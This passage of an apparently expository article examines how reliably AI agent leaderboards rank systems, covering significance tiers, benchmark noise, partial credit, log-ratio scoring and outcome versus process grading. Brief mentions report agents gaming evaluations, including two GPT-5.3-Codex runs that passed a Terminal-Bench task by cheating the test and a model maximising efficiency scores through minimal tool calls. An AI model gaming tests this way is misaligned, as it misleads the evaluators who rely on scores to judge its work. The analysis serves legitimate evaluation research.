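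A weak test could produce the same result, so Dong and colleagues checked how small a gap their test could detect. On SWE-bench Verified, it detects a difference of about 6.3 points 80% of the time, and it sorted ten real entries spaced 5.7 points apart into ten separate tiers. The largest gap between neighbors in today's top ten is 1.4 points, and the whole top ten spans only 3.6. The top ten were further apart in September 2024, spanning 19.2 points, so they formed three tiers.

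A tier boundary can separate two agents that the data can't tell apart. On OSWorld-Verified, the top two agents form the first tier and the third agent starts the second, even though the third is significantly worse only than the first. The number of tiers also depends on the method. *Coding Agents Have Converged* divides the top 30 on SWE-bench Verified into tiers of 8, 12 and 10, or into 19 and 11 after correcting for the number of comparisons. Dong and colleagues put 23 of their top 30 in the first tier. A shared tier means only that the evidence for a difference is too weak, not that the agents are equal.

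*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) avoids the arbitrary boundary by giving each agent a range of ranks. If two of ten agents are significantly better than a given agent and three are significantly worse, that agent's range is 3 to 7.

They also show that a test can find false differences when tasks come from the same code repository, because an agent that understands one part of a project tends to do well on related tasks. In their simulation, eight equally good systems attempted ten tasks from each of 40 repositories. Treating all 400 tasks as independent produced a false split 18.8% of the time, and accounting for shared repositories cut this to 3.5%. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from only 12 repositories, and the shuffling method treats each task as independent, so if anything, Dong and colleagues probably find too many differences.

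### Deleting passes at random

SWE-ABS's strengthened tests changed the order of many agents on SWE-bench Verified. Dong and colleagues wanted to know whether this was more reordering than chance would produce, so they ran a control:

1. They took the top 30 agents as of September 1, 2026, and applied the strengthened tests. The median agent lost 17.7% of its passes.
2. They counted how many neighbors changed order. Of the 18 neighboring pairs that weren't tied to begin with, 8 reversed.
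3. They went back to the original verdicts and deleted the same share of passes at random, paying no attention to whether the patches worked.
4. They counted the reversals again. Random deletion typically reversed 8 pairs too, and 95% of the time the number was between 4 and 11.

If every agent lost the same share of its passes, the order wouldn't change, but random deletion removes a few more passes from some agents than from others. Suppose each pass has a 17.7% chance of deletion. An agent with 390 passes then loses 69 on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.5. The difference between two such agents' losses has a standard deviation of about 11 passes, or 2 points. Agents in adjacent ranks are typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, so they are almost as likely to switch order as to keep it. If the chance were exactly half, 18 such pairs would produce nine reversals on average.

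So the 8 reversals are not evidence that the original tests misordered the agents. Dong and colleagues conclude that the order of neighbors is noise. The control alone can't prove this, because a perfect correction of an arbitrary order would also reverse about half the pairs. In 11 of the 18 pairs, the original tests inflated one agent's score significantly more than the other's, and by more than the gap between them. The stronger tests therefore correct the record of which agent solved more of these 500 tasks, but they don't establish which would solve more new ones, since no neighboring pair differs significantly after the correction either.

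The correction is more informative about the leading group, which shrinks from 23 agents to 5. Agents lose between 10.8% and 23.2% of their passes, more variation than luck would produce. Deleting passes at random would be unlikely to shrink the group like this, since it would lower every agent's score by about the same amount and add noise. Someone choosing an agent can now rule out the 18 that are significantly behind the new leader. Those 18 remain almost impossible to rank against each other, since only 1 of their 153 pairs differs significantly.

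These results assume that SWE-ABS's verdicts are correct, but some of its rejections are debatable, and it rechecks only patches that passed, so it can't find patches that were wrongly failed. Dong and colleagues could only simulate those errors, because nobody has published how often they occur for each agent. When they assumed the same error rate for every agent, correcting for the errors didn't separate any agents with neighboring ranks. When they assumed different rates, the correction separated neighbors in at most 9% of simulations.

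### Huang's test for a single pair

Someone deciding between two agents doesn't need tiers for the whole leaderboard. Huang proposes a procedure for one pair at a time:

- **State the target (the estimand), including the mix of tasks.**
- **Check that both agents have runs on every kind of task in the target.** If one doesn't, the comparison is *unsupported*.
- **Estimate the gap on that mix of tasks, with a 95% interval.** Huang resamples the tasks to get the interval.
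- **Apply a practical margin.** The default is 2 points, but a team that knows what it would cost to switch agents should set its own.

If the interval includes zero or the gap is below the margin, the pair is *underpowered*. If expert labels and an automatic grader produce different winners, as they did with Claude and GPT-4o on AgentRewardBench, it is *verifier-sensitive*. If changing the task mix reverses a supported winner, or clearly moves the gap by more than the margin, it is *target-sensitive*. If none of these applies, it is *stable*. Huang tested these four categories on simulated agents with a known order, and pairs were classified correctly in 95.7% to 100% of cases, depending on the scenario.

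Live-SWE-agent with Claude 4.5 Opus and TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code have SWE-bench Verified pass rates of 0.792 and 0.788, respectively. Huang's target weights the 12 repositories equally, so that the ones with the most tasks don't dominate. Both agents have runs in every repository, so the comparison is supported. On this target, Live-SWE-agent scores 0.768 (interval 0.690 to 0.833) and TRAE scores 0.780 (0.694 to 0.846). The order reverses, but the 1.2-point gap is below the 2-point margin. The pair is underpowered, and neither order counts as established.

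Equal weighting is only one possible target, so Huang also calculates how far the task mix would have to move before the leader changes. Suppose 70% of a benchmark's tasks come from repository X, where agent A leads by 6 points, and 30% come from repository Y, where A trails by 4. Overall, A leads by

0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 4 = 3 points

A's lead shrinks by 1 point for every 10 percentage points of weight moved from X to Y. After 30 have moved, the mix is 40% X and 60% Y, and the lead is gone. Huang calls the size of this change the sign-flip radius. It adds the weight removed from X to the weight gained by Y, so here it is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Moving just 10 points of weight, for a radius of 0.2, would reduce the lead to the 2-point margin. A small radius suggests that the winner depends on which projects the benchmark's designers happened to include.

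Of the 45 pairs in SWE-bench Verified's top ten, 5 are stable, 1 is target-sensitive and 39 are underpowered. Weighting repositories equally changes the gap by at least 2 points in 31 of them, but the uncertainty is usually larger than the change. Even the 5 stable labels hold only for a pair chosen in advance. When Huang widened the intervals to cover all 45 comparisons at once, every interval included zero. Giving small repositories the same weight as large ones makes the estimates less precise, which may explain some of the underpowered labels. But Dong and colleagues used the original task mix and also found no significant pairs.

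On tau2-bench, Huang compared four agents across the airline, retail and telecom domains, and the comparisons were underpowered for all six pairs. Scoring by pass@4 instead of single attempts had a much bigger effect, raising scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points. Pass@4 suits a user who can check several attempts and keep the good one, but not a company whose agent gets one chance with each customer. A ranking that scored some agents by one rule and some by the other would be meaningless.

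Cost changed which agent came out ahead. Huang lowered each agent's success rate by a penalty for every dollar spent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led until the penalty reached 5.14 percentage points per dollar, when o4-mini overtook it. Claude was therefore the better choice only if a successful run was worth more than about $19.50. The data didn't show which of the two succeeded more often, so cost is a sensible way to choose between them.

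### Running the same agent twice

Some of the uncertainty comes from the agents themselves. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word). Each of the 12 combinations attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. A combination's best and worst benchmark scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was usually about 1.5 points.

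Repeated runs of the same model differed even at temperature zero, a setting that should make the output identical each time. They differed because the software and hardware that run the model introduce tiny numerical differences. In one Django task, two runs by Qwen3-32B were identical for the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words). Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and looked in a single file, while the other went to check the Django source code and searched a whole directory. The first run put the new method in the wrong place and broke the file, but the second solved the task.

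The study also shows that this matters when scores are close. With the R2E-Gym scaffold, Devstral-2 averaged 34.9% and DeepSWE-preview 34.4%, both with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so a single run of each would put DeepSWE-preview ahead about 40% of the time. With the other scaffold, nano-agent, Devstral-2 led by 63.5% to 31.4%, a gap too large for chance to plausibly reverse.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs of each agent a comparison needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference:

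n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference. If σ is 1.5 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes 2 runs of each agent, a 2-point difference takes 9 and a 1-point difference takes 36. By the same formula, the 0.4-point gap in Huang's example would take about 220. Even then, the result would apply only to those 500 tasks, because repeating runs doesn't reduce the uncertainty about other tasks.

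The noise can be worse for a team with one particular job. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. Results varied more between identical runs than between the averages of the six pairings. Comparing three runs of one pairing with three of another put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and separating the agents reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Three runs were therefore too few to rank the agents reliably, but keeping the best of the three that followed the rules gave a reliably better program than a single attempt.

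Benchmark developers can remove some of this noise. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, every task has an eight-hour time limit and enough computing power that the machine rarely affects the result. Frontier models now seldom run out of time.

### Rankings that do hold up

Leaderboards are still useful. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 22 agent benchmarks and estimated how much of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between systems. On a scale from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise), the estimates for agent configurations ranged from 0.935 to 0.994, so their rankings should largely hold on a new set of similar tasks.

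This fits with the ties at the top, because a ranking is more reliable when it includes both very good and very bad agents. *Coding Agents Have Converged* reports that a related measure for SWE-bench Verified is 0.994 across all 134 submissions but only 0.475 within the top ten. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, likewise found that broad rankings stay stable across scaffolds and over time, even when the scores shift.

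Hardy and colleagues found much lower reliability, from 0.148 to 0.841, for rankings of the underlying models. Most of these benchmarks tested each model with only a few scaffolds, and the models rank differently depending on the scaffold. Adding any number of similar tasks would raise that reliability by less than 0.1, so a benchmark meant to rank models should test each one with more scaffolds instead.

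Some benchmarks can separate even models with adjacent ranks. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), 34 of the 36 pairs among nine models differ significantly on about 160 tasks, and the two exceptions are adjacent pairs with gaps of 1.2 and 1.9 points. *APEX-Accounting* uses a more lenient correction for multiple comparisons than Dong and colleagues did, but its gaps are also larger. Whether close ranks are ties therefore has to be checked for each leaderboard and each part of it.

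### Other reversals under the same test

Anyone who claims that stricter grading reverses the ranking of two agents should show that deleting passes at random wouldn't do the same. The table applies this standard to three reversals from earlier sections. In each case, every pass has the same chance of deletion, equal to the two agents' combined rejection rate. The probabilities are estimates from the published counts, assuming that passes are independent.

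| Reversal | Passes rejected | Chance that random deletion reverses the pair | Chance that it does so by as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost: GPT-4o and GPT-4, both with SWE-agent | 4 of 55 and 2 of 54 | 26% | 26% |
| SWE-ABS: TRAE and live-SWE-agent | 83 of 394 and 60 of 387 | 30% | 2% |
| Procedure-Aware Evaluation: Mistral and Kimi, retail | 76% and 56% | 18% | under 1% |

The first reversal comes from the SWE-bench Lite results that Yu and colleagues corrected with UTBoost. GPT-4o went from one task ahead to one task behind. Random deletion would produce this reversal about a quarter of the time, so it is no evidence of a difference between the two systems.

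SWE-ABS's reversal at the top is harder to dismiss, since deleting tasks at random would leave live-SWE-agent 16 tasks ahead only 2% of the time. That would be fairly strong evidence if the pair had been chosen in advance. But this pair stood out because it finished at the top, and a few of the 435 pairs among the 30 agents should shift this much by luck.

Mistral and Kimi easily meet this test. Deleting passes at random would leave Mistral about 2 points ahead of Kimi on average, but the rule-based gate left it 11 points behind. The pair would still meet the test if the four attempts at each task gave no more information than one. The study compared only three models, so there were only two other pairs in which a reversal could have appeared by chance.

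The test also applies to the process scores that Sahoo and colleagues used to label some passes as lucky. Removing those passes swapped the ranks of one pair among eight models. Deleting the same share of passes (10.7%) at random would swap at least one pair about 40% of the time, so this swap could easily be due to chance.

Their full quality ranking needs a different control because it replaces the pass rate instead of deleting passes. Repeating the same evaluation gives a rough one. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) reports three rounds of runs by the same eight agents. Any two rounds disagree on two or three of the 28 pairs, for a Kendall's tau of 0.79 to 0.86, and all the swaps are between agents with similar scores. The quality ranking reversed 13 of the 28 pairs, which rerunning the agents would be very unlikely to do. That change comes mostly from averaging quality over successful runs only.

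## Scoring how well a task was done instead of pass or fail

Two agents may tie on a leaderboard because they are equally good, or because the pass rate records too little of what they did. A nearly finished task gets no credit, and a program that runs ten times faster than required gets the same score as one that barely qualifies. Some researchers would keep the tasks but grade each run on a scale, which they think would separate many of the tied agents.

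### Credit for unfinished work

*AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2024) introduced the progress rate, a common partial-credit measure for language-model agents. The paper tested 19 models on nine kinds of task, and many of the weaker models were hard to compare because they almost never succeeded, so it split tasks into subgoals. To put a clean egg in the microwave, for example, an agent has to open the fridge, take out an egg, wash it and put it in the microwave. The progress rate is the largest share of subgoals the agent has met at any point in the run, so an agent that takes out the egg and then gets stuck scores 2/4 = 0.5.

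To check the measure, four of the researchers rated the progress of 60 runs for each of eight kinds of task without seeing the automatic score. The correlation between their ratings and the automatic scores was above 0.95 for every kind of task. Progress rates also differed more than success rates between some weak models. Mistral-7b succeeded on 3.9% of tasks and Llama2-13b on 2.1%, but their progress rates were 24.6% and 18.9%.

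In the published averages, the progress rate and the success rate order only 11 of 171 pairs of models differently. In one of these pairs, CodeLlama-34b leads CodeLlama-13b on progress (30.0% to 25.8%) but trails on success (7.6% to 10.0%), partly because the 34b model often failed to output the "finish" action after using its tools. Ma and colleagues consider the progress rate the better guide to ability in such cases, though a company that needs the agent to finish its tasks would probably prefer the success rate.

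Writing subgoals by hand is slow, and Ma and colleagues had to edit about 5% of the problems so that each had a single sequence of subgoals. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) instead uses an LLM judge to check each run against short written notes, which takes less work but makes the score depend on the judge.

Partial credit matters most on long tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 desktop tasks that take a person a median of 1.6 hours, with an average of 27 checkpoints each. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% when both could take several actions per step. Their partial scores were 48.9% and 49.5%, which reverses the order, but that gap is far too small to be meaningful. The two models get about equally far. The pass rate is more useful here because it suggests that Opus 4.7 finishes more often, though its lead is only about six tasks.

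Small leads in partial credit can also depend on the judge. *Bank-World* (2026) tests agents on banking work. Claude Opus had the highest average partial credit on multi-turn tasks with one LLM judge, but Gemini led with another, 0.571 to 0.566. Opus had the most full passes with both judges.

Scoring how well agents did a task often leaves their ranking unchanged. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law. Ranking the agents by the share of grading criteria they met gives the same order as ranking them by pass rate, apart from one tie in the pass rate. One likely reason is that agents that pass more often also come closer to passing when they fail. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), the strongest agents' failed runs passed about 65% of the individual test cases, compared with about 52% for the weakest agents'.

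### Credit above the pass mark

Partial credit stops helping once most agents reach the pass mark. Dong and colleagues, who found that the top ten on SWE-bench Verified form a single tier, argue that many benchmarks also compare each run with a reference, such as a human expert's solution, and give no credit for beating it.

*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) collects 40 past programming contests in which nobody knows the best possible answer. In one, the program chooses delivery requests on a map and plans the shortest route it can find to serve them. The official score converts a program's rank among the human contestants into a number that usually falls between 0 and 3,500.

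Dong and colleagues took released results for 145 models and scored the same runs in four ways:

| Scoring rule | Tiers among the top ten |
|---|---|
| Official contest score | 3 |
| Pass if the run matches the median human | 1 |
| Partial credit up to the median human, none above | 1 |
| Partial credit with extra credit above the median human | 3 |

Nearly half of all runs beat the median human, and five models passed 39 of the 40 contests by that standard. Neither pass/fail scoring nor partial credit for runs below the median could separate those models. When Dong and colleagues still failed runs below the median but gave extra credit for the margin above it, all three tiers returned. With only 40 tasks, the evidence for at least two tiers is stronger than the evidence for exactly three. Scoring with extra credit produced at least two tiers in 99.6% of resamples, while pass/fail scoring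 always produced one.

### The clipped log-ratio score

Dong and colleagues derive their formula for extra credit from two requirements. Let J be the quantity that a task measures, such as a program's running time, and let J_base be its value before the agent starts.

The first requirement is that the score shouldn't depend on the unit. Measuring J in seconds or milliseconds should give the same score, so the score can depend only on the ratio x = J/J_base.

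The second is that successive improvements should add up. If one change doubles a program's speed and another triples it, the credit for the sixfold improvement should equal the credit for doubling plus the credit for tripling. In general,

f(xy) = f(x) + f(y)

The only continuous functions that satisfy this are multiples of the logarithm, f(x) = k log x. Dong and colleagues choose k separately for each task so that the reference solution, with value J_ref, scores exactly 1. They then set negative scores to 0 and cap the rest at 3:

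s = G × min(3, max(0, log(J/J_base) / log(J_ref/J_base)))

G is 1 if the result passes a correctness check and 0 otherwise, so a fast program that gives wrong answers scores 0. An agent's final score is the average over tasks.

Suppose a database query takes 8 seconds and an expert's version takes 2 seconds:

| Agent's version | Ratio of logarithms | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | −0.16 | 0 |
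| 4 seconds | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| 1 second | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 seconds | 3.16 | 3 |
| 0.1 seconds, wrong results | 3.16 | 0 |

Every halving of the time adds 0.5 until the score reaches the cap. A linear score, which measures how far the agent moved from the baseline toward the reference, depends on how we measure speed. For the 1-second version, it is (8 − 1)/(8 − 2) = 1.17 if we measure seconds per query, but (8 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 2.33 if we measure how many times faster the query runs than the baseline. The log-ratio is 1.5 either way. A few tasks also dominated the linear score on ALE-Bench, where the top 5% of tasks contributed 79% of the total, compared with 11% for the log-ratio.

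The cap is needed because some references barely improve on the baseline. *SWE-fficiency* (2025) has 498 tasks in which agents speed up real software, and the expert's version of one program is only 1.001 times as fast as the original. Without a cap, an agent that doubled that program's speed would score log 2/log 1.001, or about 693. *NatureBench* (2026) describes a similar problem with negative scores. When a published result is near the maximum, the denominator is so small that a moderate agent gets a huge negative score. The cap of 3 is a convention, but it affected only 4% of ALE-Bench runs, and changing it to 2 or removing it left the tiers the same.

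The second requirement is easier to dispute. It gives a cut from 8 seconds to 4 the same credit as a cut from 0.2 seconds to 0.1, but the person waiting for the query may not notice the smaller cut. The logarithm follows from this requirement, so anyone who rejects the requirement for a particular task needs a different score.

### Why a higher bar only moves the problem

When most agents pass a benchmark, its developers usually release a harder version. Dong and colleagues tested the simplest form of this remedy, raising the pass mark on the same tasks. They divided the ALE-Bench models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later:

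| Scoring rule | Tiers, earlier top ten | Tiers, later top ten | Earlier models with zero on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Match the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| One bar chosen to separate the earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| A bar for each task that half the earlier models pass | 1 | 1 | 4% |
| Six bars for each task | 2 | 3 | 0% |
| Clipped log-ratio | 2 | 3 | 0% |

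A single pass threshold separates only the agents whose ability is close to it, because much stronger agents pass almost every task and much weaker ones fail almost every task. Raising the threshold to separate the best agents therefore makes the rest impossible to compare. Using several thresholds solves this, but the number of thresholds a run meets is itself a graded score.

The result is a good argument against simply raising a threshold. It is weaker evidence about new benchmark versions, which usually add harder tasks too, because Dong and colleagues didn't simulate harder tasks. They also had to estimate the release dates of 63 later models, although the 32 models with verifiable dates gave the same number of tiers.

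Graded credit hardly changed the order of the models. Among the later models, Kendall's tau with the human-style contest rating was 0.91 for pass/fail scoring against the median human and 0.94 for the clipped log-ratio, and the difference could be due to chance. The rating also comes from the models' results in the same contests, so it doesn't independently confirm either order. Graded credit did make it possible to tell that the leading models differ.

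### What Terminal-Bench measures and throws away

In one Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, the agent must speed up a slow database query. The test measures the new query's running time, checks that it is below a threshold, and discards the number. Dong and colleagues found that 18 of the benchmark's 89 tasks work this way.

They reran 13 of these tasks, changing the tests only so that they printed the number. Four models (GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro) attempted each task three times with the same scaffold, for 156 runs costing about $115. Pass/fail scoring separated GPT-5.3-Codex from the other three, but couldn't separate those three from each other.

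The tied models sometimes produced very different results. On a task to speed up a financial portfolio calculation, all their runs passed, but Claude Opus 5 had a median speedup of 10.9 times, compared with 1.3 times for each of the others. On a task to recover a neural network, the models' median errors ranged from 0.016 to 0.60. Of all the passing runs, 69% beat the reference solution.

These differences are useful to someone who has one of these jobs to do, but they are weaker evidence for a new overall ranking, because a model that leads by a factor of ten on one task can trail on another. Using the printed numbers, Dong and colleagues could separate four of the six pairs of models instead of three. The extra pair was Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (p = 0.031), and that difference disappeared when they compared only passing runs.

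It is also unclear how much credit an agent deserves for exceeding a stated target. The re-run didn't change the tasks, so an agent that stops at a stated target has done what the user asked. Benchmark designers who want to reward the fastest program should state that in the task instructions.

The printed numbers had another use. Two GPT-5.3-Codex runs had passed by cheating the test, and both stood out because of their unusual measurements.

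### Where graded credit doesn't help

Most agent tasks don't produce a number like this. Dong and colleagues looked at 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from OSWorld-Verified and 20 from tau2-bench, and found none that did. Because the samples are small, the true share of such tasks could be as high as 10% to 15%. But for most bug fixes or customer requests, there is no obvious way to do better than a correct result.

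Even when a task has a numeric score, using it can make a ranking less clear. MLE-bench tests agents on past machine-learning competitions and awards medals. Ranking by medals separates the top ten agents into four tiers, but ranking by graded score separates them into three. Only 10.8% of runs beat the gold-medal standard, so there are few results to compare above it, and a few extreme results add noise. Graded credit above a reference standard helps mainly when many agents already reach that standard.

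The way a benchmark combines its graded scores matters just as much. SWE-fficiency divides each agent's speedup by the expert's and takes the harmonic mean over tasks, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/ratio. If an agent matches the expert on 497 tasks but gets only a thousandth of the expert's speedup on one, its score is

498 / (497 + 1000) = 0.33

One bad task can cut an agent's score by two-thirds. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* that the worst ten tasks accounted for 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight in each of eight agents' scores.

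In the published results, ranking the eight agents by harmonic mean orders 11 of the 28 pairs differently from ranking them by the number of tasks on which they beat the expert. When Chen, Sun and colleagues limited the penalty for any one task, the number fell to 3. So most of these reversals come from the penalty for a few very bad results, not from measuring speed on a scale. Some users may want that penalty, since one extremely slow operation can make a whole system unusable, but it largely determines the ranking.

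A graded score can also fail to reflect the best idea. In *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), agents try to outperform code from published research after the benchmark's developers have removed the paper's main contribution. One task concerns private database lookups, where the server must not learn which entry a client wants. Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced part of each reply with two checksums, which reduced the data sent far more than any other passing run. The pass result did not reflect the size of this reduction, and GPT-6.1 Sol got a slightly higher graded score even though it reduced the data much less. Mang and colleagues noticed the idea only when they read the code.

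### Comparing how quickly agents make progress

Some researchers would judge a run by when it makes progress as well as by its final result. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) directly compares two agents' runs on the same task. If both agents make equal progress, the one that got there sooner counts as better.

The basic quantity is time-to-return, written g(R), which is the first step at which a run has earned at least a share R of the task's credit. If the run never gets that far, g(R) is infinite. Suppose a task has four equal subgoals and neither agent finishes:

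| Share of credit | X reaches it at step | Y reaches it at step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 8 |
| 1.00 | never | never |

The success rate scores this as a tie, and so does partial credit, since both agents end at 0.75. Diaz proposes three rules that can break the tie:

- **Lexicographic return** looks only at the highest level where the times differ. That is 0.75, which Y reached first, so Y wins outright and X's preference score is −1.
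- **Return-paired preference** compares the times at every level and weights each comparison by the credit it covers. X was first to two levels and Y to one, so X wins by 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25.
- **Interval-paired preference** compares how long each agent took to get from one level to the next. X was faster to the first subgoal, but Y needed 1 step instead of 2 for the second and 2 instead of 8 for the third. Y wins by 0.25.

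If the records contain only success and the number of steps, all three rules give the same answer. Diaz averages the preferences over tasks and, to rank more than two agents, fits a model that gives each agent a strength based on its pairwise results.

An example with five tasks shows why Diaz prefers direct comparisons to separate averages:

| Task | Steps taken by A | Steps taken by B |
|---|---|---|
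| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 11 | 10 |
| 3 | 11 | 10 |
| 4 | 11 | 10 |
| 5 | 1 | failed |

A has a higher success rate than B (100% to 80%) and averages fewer steps on its successes (7.2 to 7.75). But on the four of five tasks that both agents solved, B is faster each time, averaging 7.75 steps to A's 8.75. A's overall average is lower because it includes the quick task that B failed. Averaging only over successes also raised GPT-4o's place in the AgentLens quality ranking.

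Diaz is right that the two averages misrepresent speed, but the preference rules then make B the overall winner, by (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. B saved a single step on each of four tasks and failed the fifth, and many users would prefer A. Even lexicographic return, which ranks success above speed within each task, gives one saved step on one task the same weight as a failure on another. A user who cares most about success could compare success rates across the whole benchmark first and use speed only to break ties, which would make A the winner.

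Dong and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting cost separately from quality. When they combined the two on ALE-Bench, the ranking of the later models correlated negatively with the contest rating (tau = −0.35). Changing the assumed value of quality relative to cost from 0.5 to 2 reversed 129 of 137 neighboring pairs.

### Fewer ties, mostly the same order

Diaz tested the rules on records from five families of benchmarks. The middle column below gives the share of single-task comparisons that end in a tie. The last column gives the share of agent pairs that differ significantly, after a correction for the number of comparisons:

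| Measure | Ties | Significant pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 74.9% | 58.5% |
| Final partial credit | 49.7% | 73.4% |
| Lexicographic return | 33.9% | 77.8% |
| Return-paired preference | 34.8% | 78.4% |
| Interval-paired preference | 35.1% | 73.8% |

The extra differences don't seem to be false positives. When Diaz compared runs of the same model as if they came from two different models, none of the measures showed a significant difference.

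A finer measure can break ties without changing the ranking. If agents A and B tie on 75 of 100 tasks and A wins most of the rest, breaking the ties may only make A's lead more certain. Diaz reports that the measures generally agree on the order of the agents, though some swap places. The drop in ties from 75% to 35% is therefore evidence that pass/fail scoring is inefficient, but it doesn't show that pass/fail rankings are wrong.

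Most of the gain in significant pairs comes from partial credit, which doesn't use time. On the three sets of language-agent records that include partial credit, the shares of significant pairs under return-paired preference and final partial credit differ by at most 2 percentage points. Nearly all of the remaining gain comes from the OpenHands Index, a collection of coding and research benchmarks whose records contain only success and the number of steps. There, the share of significant pairs rises from 55.6% to 78.0%, and every added distinction comes from step counts.

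A step isn't a fixed amount of work, however. In OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps per task when it was limited to one action per step. When it could combine actions, it averaged 161 steps but 597 actions. A measure based on steps would count the second configuration as faster even though it took more actions. Time or cost would be better for comparing agents that use different scaffolds.

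Diaz also tested whether the measures could rank agents correctly when the right order was already known. The agents worked in three simple grid worlds, where they might drive a taxi to a passenger or find a key and open a door. Diaz started with a program that always takes the best route and made 19 worse versions by replacing a growing share of its moves with random ones. The 20 programs form 190 pairs in each world, and in every pair the program with fewer random moves should rank higher.

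Success rate recovered 12.8% of these orderings, while the three preference rules recovered 94.2% to 95.8%. The gap is less impressive than it looks because the known order ranks the programs almost entirely by efficiency. Random moves make the program take longer, but it usually still reaches the goal. In two of the three worlds, success rate recovered no orderings, evidently because every version finished every task. This left the programs tied rather than ranked in the wrong order.

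Any measure that counts time has an advantage in this test. Dividing success by step count recovered 91.8% of the orderings, and discounted return, a standard measure that gives less credit for later rewards, recovered 94.0%. But the preference rules are better at detecting differences in speed. They showed statistically significant differences for 62% to 63% of pairs, compared with 47% for discounted return.

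The test can't show whether the rules would correctly rank agents that solve different numbers of tasks, or whether faster agents do better work. Diaz acknowledges that speed may not always be desirable and that the rules need validation on real agents. Coding agents are an obvious case to check, because testing code takes extra steps. If two agents both pass, these rules rank the one that skipped testing and finished sooner higher, whereas a process score such as AgentLens's would usually rank it lower.

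## The case for outcome scores, and how far finer scores can be trusted

Unlike speed-based and process scores, the pass rate gives equal credit to two agents that fix the same bug, whether or not they tested their work. Many people who build agents and benchmarks think equal credit is fair, because whoever reported the bug wanted a working program and both agents supplied one.

### Grading the result

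Anthropic argues for this approach in its guidance to engineers, saying it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took." It found that checking whether an agent used particular tools in a particular order, as developers are often tempted to do, is too brittle because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody anticipated. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also warns developers against enforcing a rigid sequence of tools for complex tasks.

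*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle in its instructions for an LLM judge of smartphone agents. An agent that opens the wrong menu and then corrects itself passes. An agent that keeps tapping after it has finished also passes, unless the extra taps undo the work.

One reason to ignore the path is that an unusual path may be a good one. AgentLens itself classifies 15 of its 122 Lucky Passes as valid solutions that differed from the reference. Process scores also depend on their designers' tastes, since the designers have to decide how much searching is too much and whether a one-line edit needs a test. The tests behind a pass rate involve choices too, but a user can check those by running the program.

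A better process doesn't guarantee a better result, either. In *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on example runs of financial research. Its score for choosing the right tools rose from 0.33 to 0.60, and its rating for logical order rose from 2.21 to 2.83 out of 5. But the quality of its final answers fell from 2.00 to 1.93, because the share of runs that ended without an answer grew from 32.1% to 43.9%. Ranking by those process scores would have placed the trained model above the original, even though it failed to answer more often. A further round of training, which taught the model to prefer the reference runs to its own weaker ones, cut the share of runs without an answer to 5.8% and raised answer quality to 2.71.

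Process measures are also easy to game. Qwen-3.5-9B got a perfect 1.000 on both of FinTrace's efficiency measures, mainly by making very few tool calls, and still finished last of 13 models overall. Agents can cheat on outcome tests as well, but training an agent to score higher on a sound outcome test makes it solve more tasks, while training it to take fewer steps may make it give up sooner.

Finally, large gaps in pass rate usually remain when evaluation is more careful. Strengthened tests reordered the leaders on SWE-bench Verified but barely changed a ranking of models whose pass rates ranged from 8% to 74%. *Coding Agents Have Converged* estimates the reliability of SWE-bench Verified scores at 0.940 within the top fifty submissions and 0.722 within the top twenty. In the top thirty, even agents five ranks apart don't differ significantly. When a finer score reorders those agents, most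 of the swaps are therefore between agents that were already effectively tied on the leaderboard.

These are good arguments, but results can be hard to grade too. On a flight-booking task in tau2-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and reached what Anthropic considers a better solution for the customer, though the airline might object. The benchmark scored it as a failure because its designers hadn't foreseen a valid solution, which is the same fault Anthropic finds in step-by-step checks. Opus 4.5 also first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the grading and used a less restrictive scaffold, the score was 95%.

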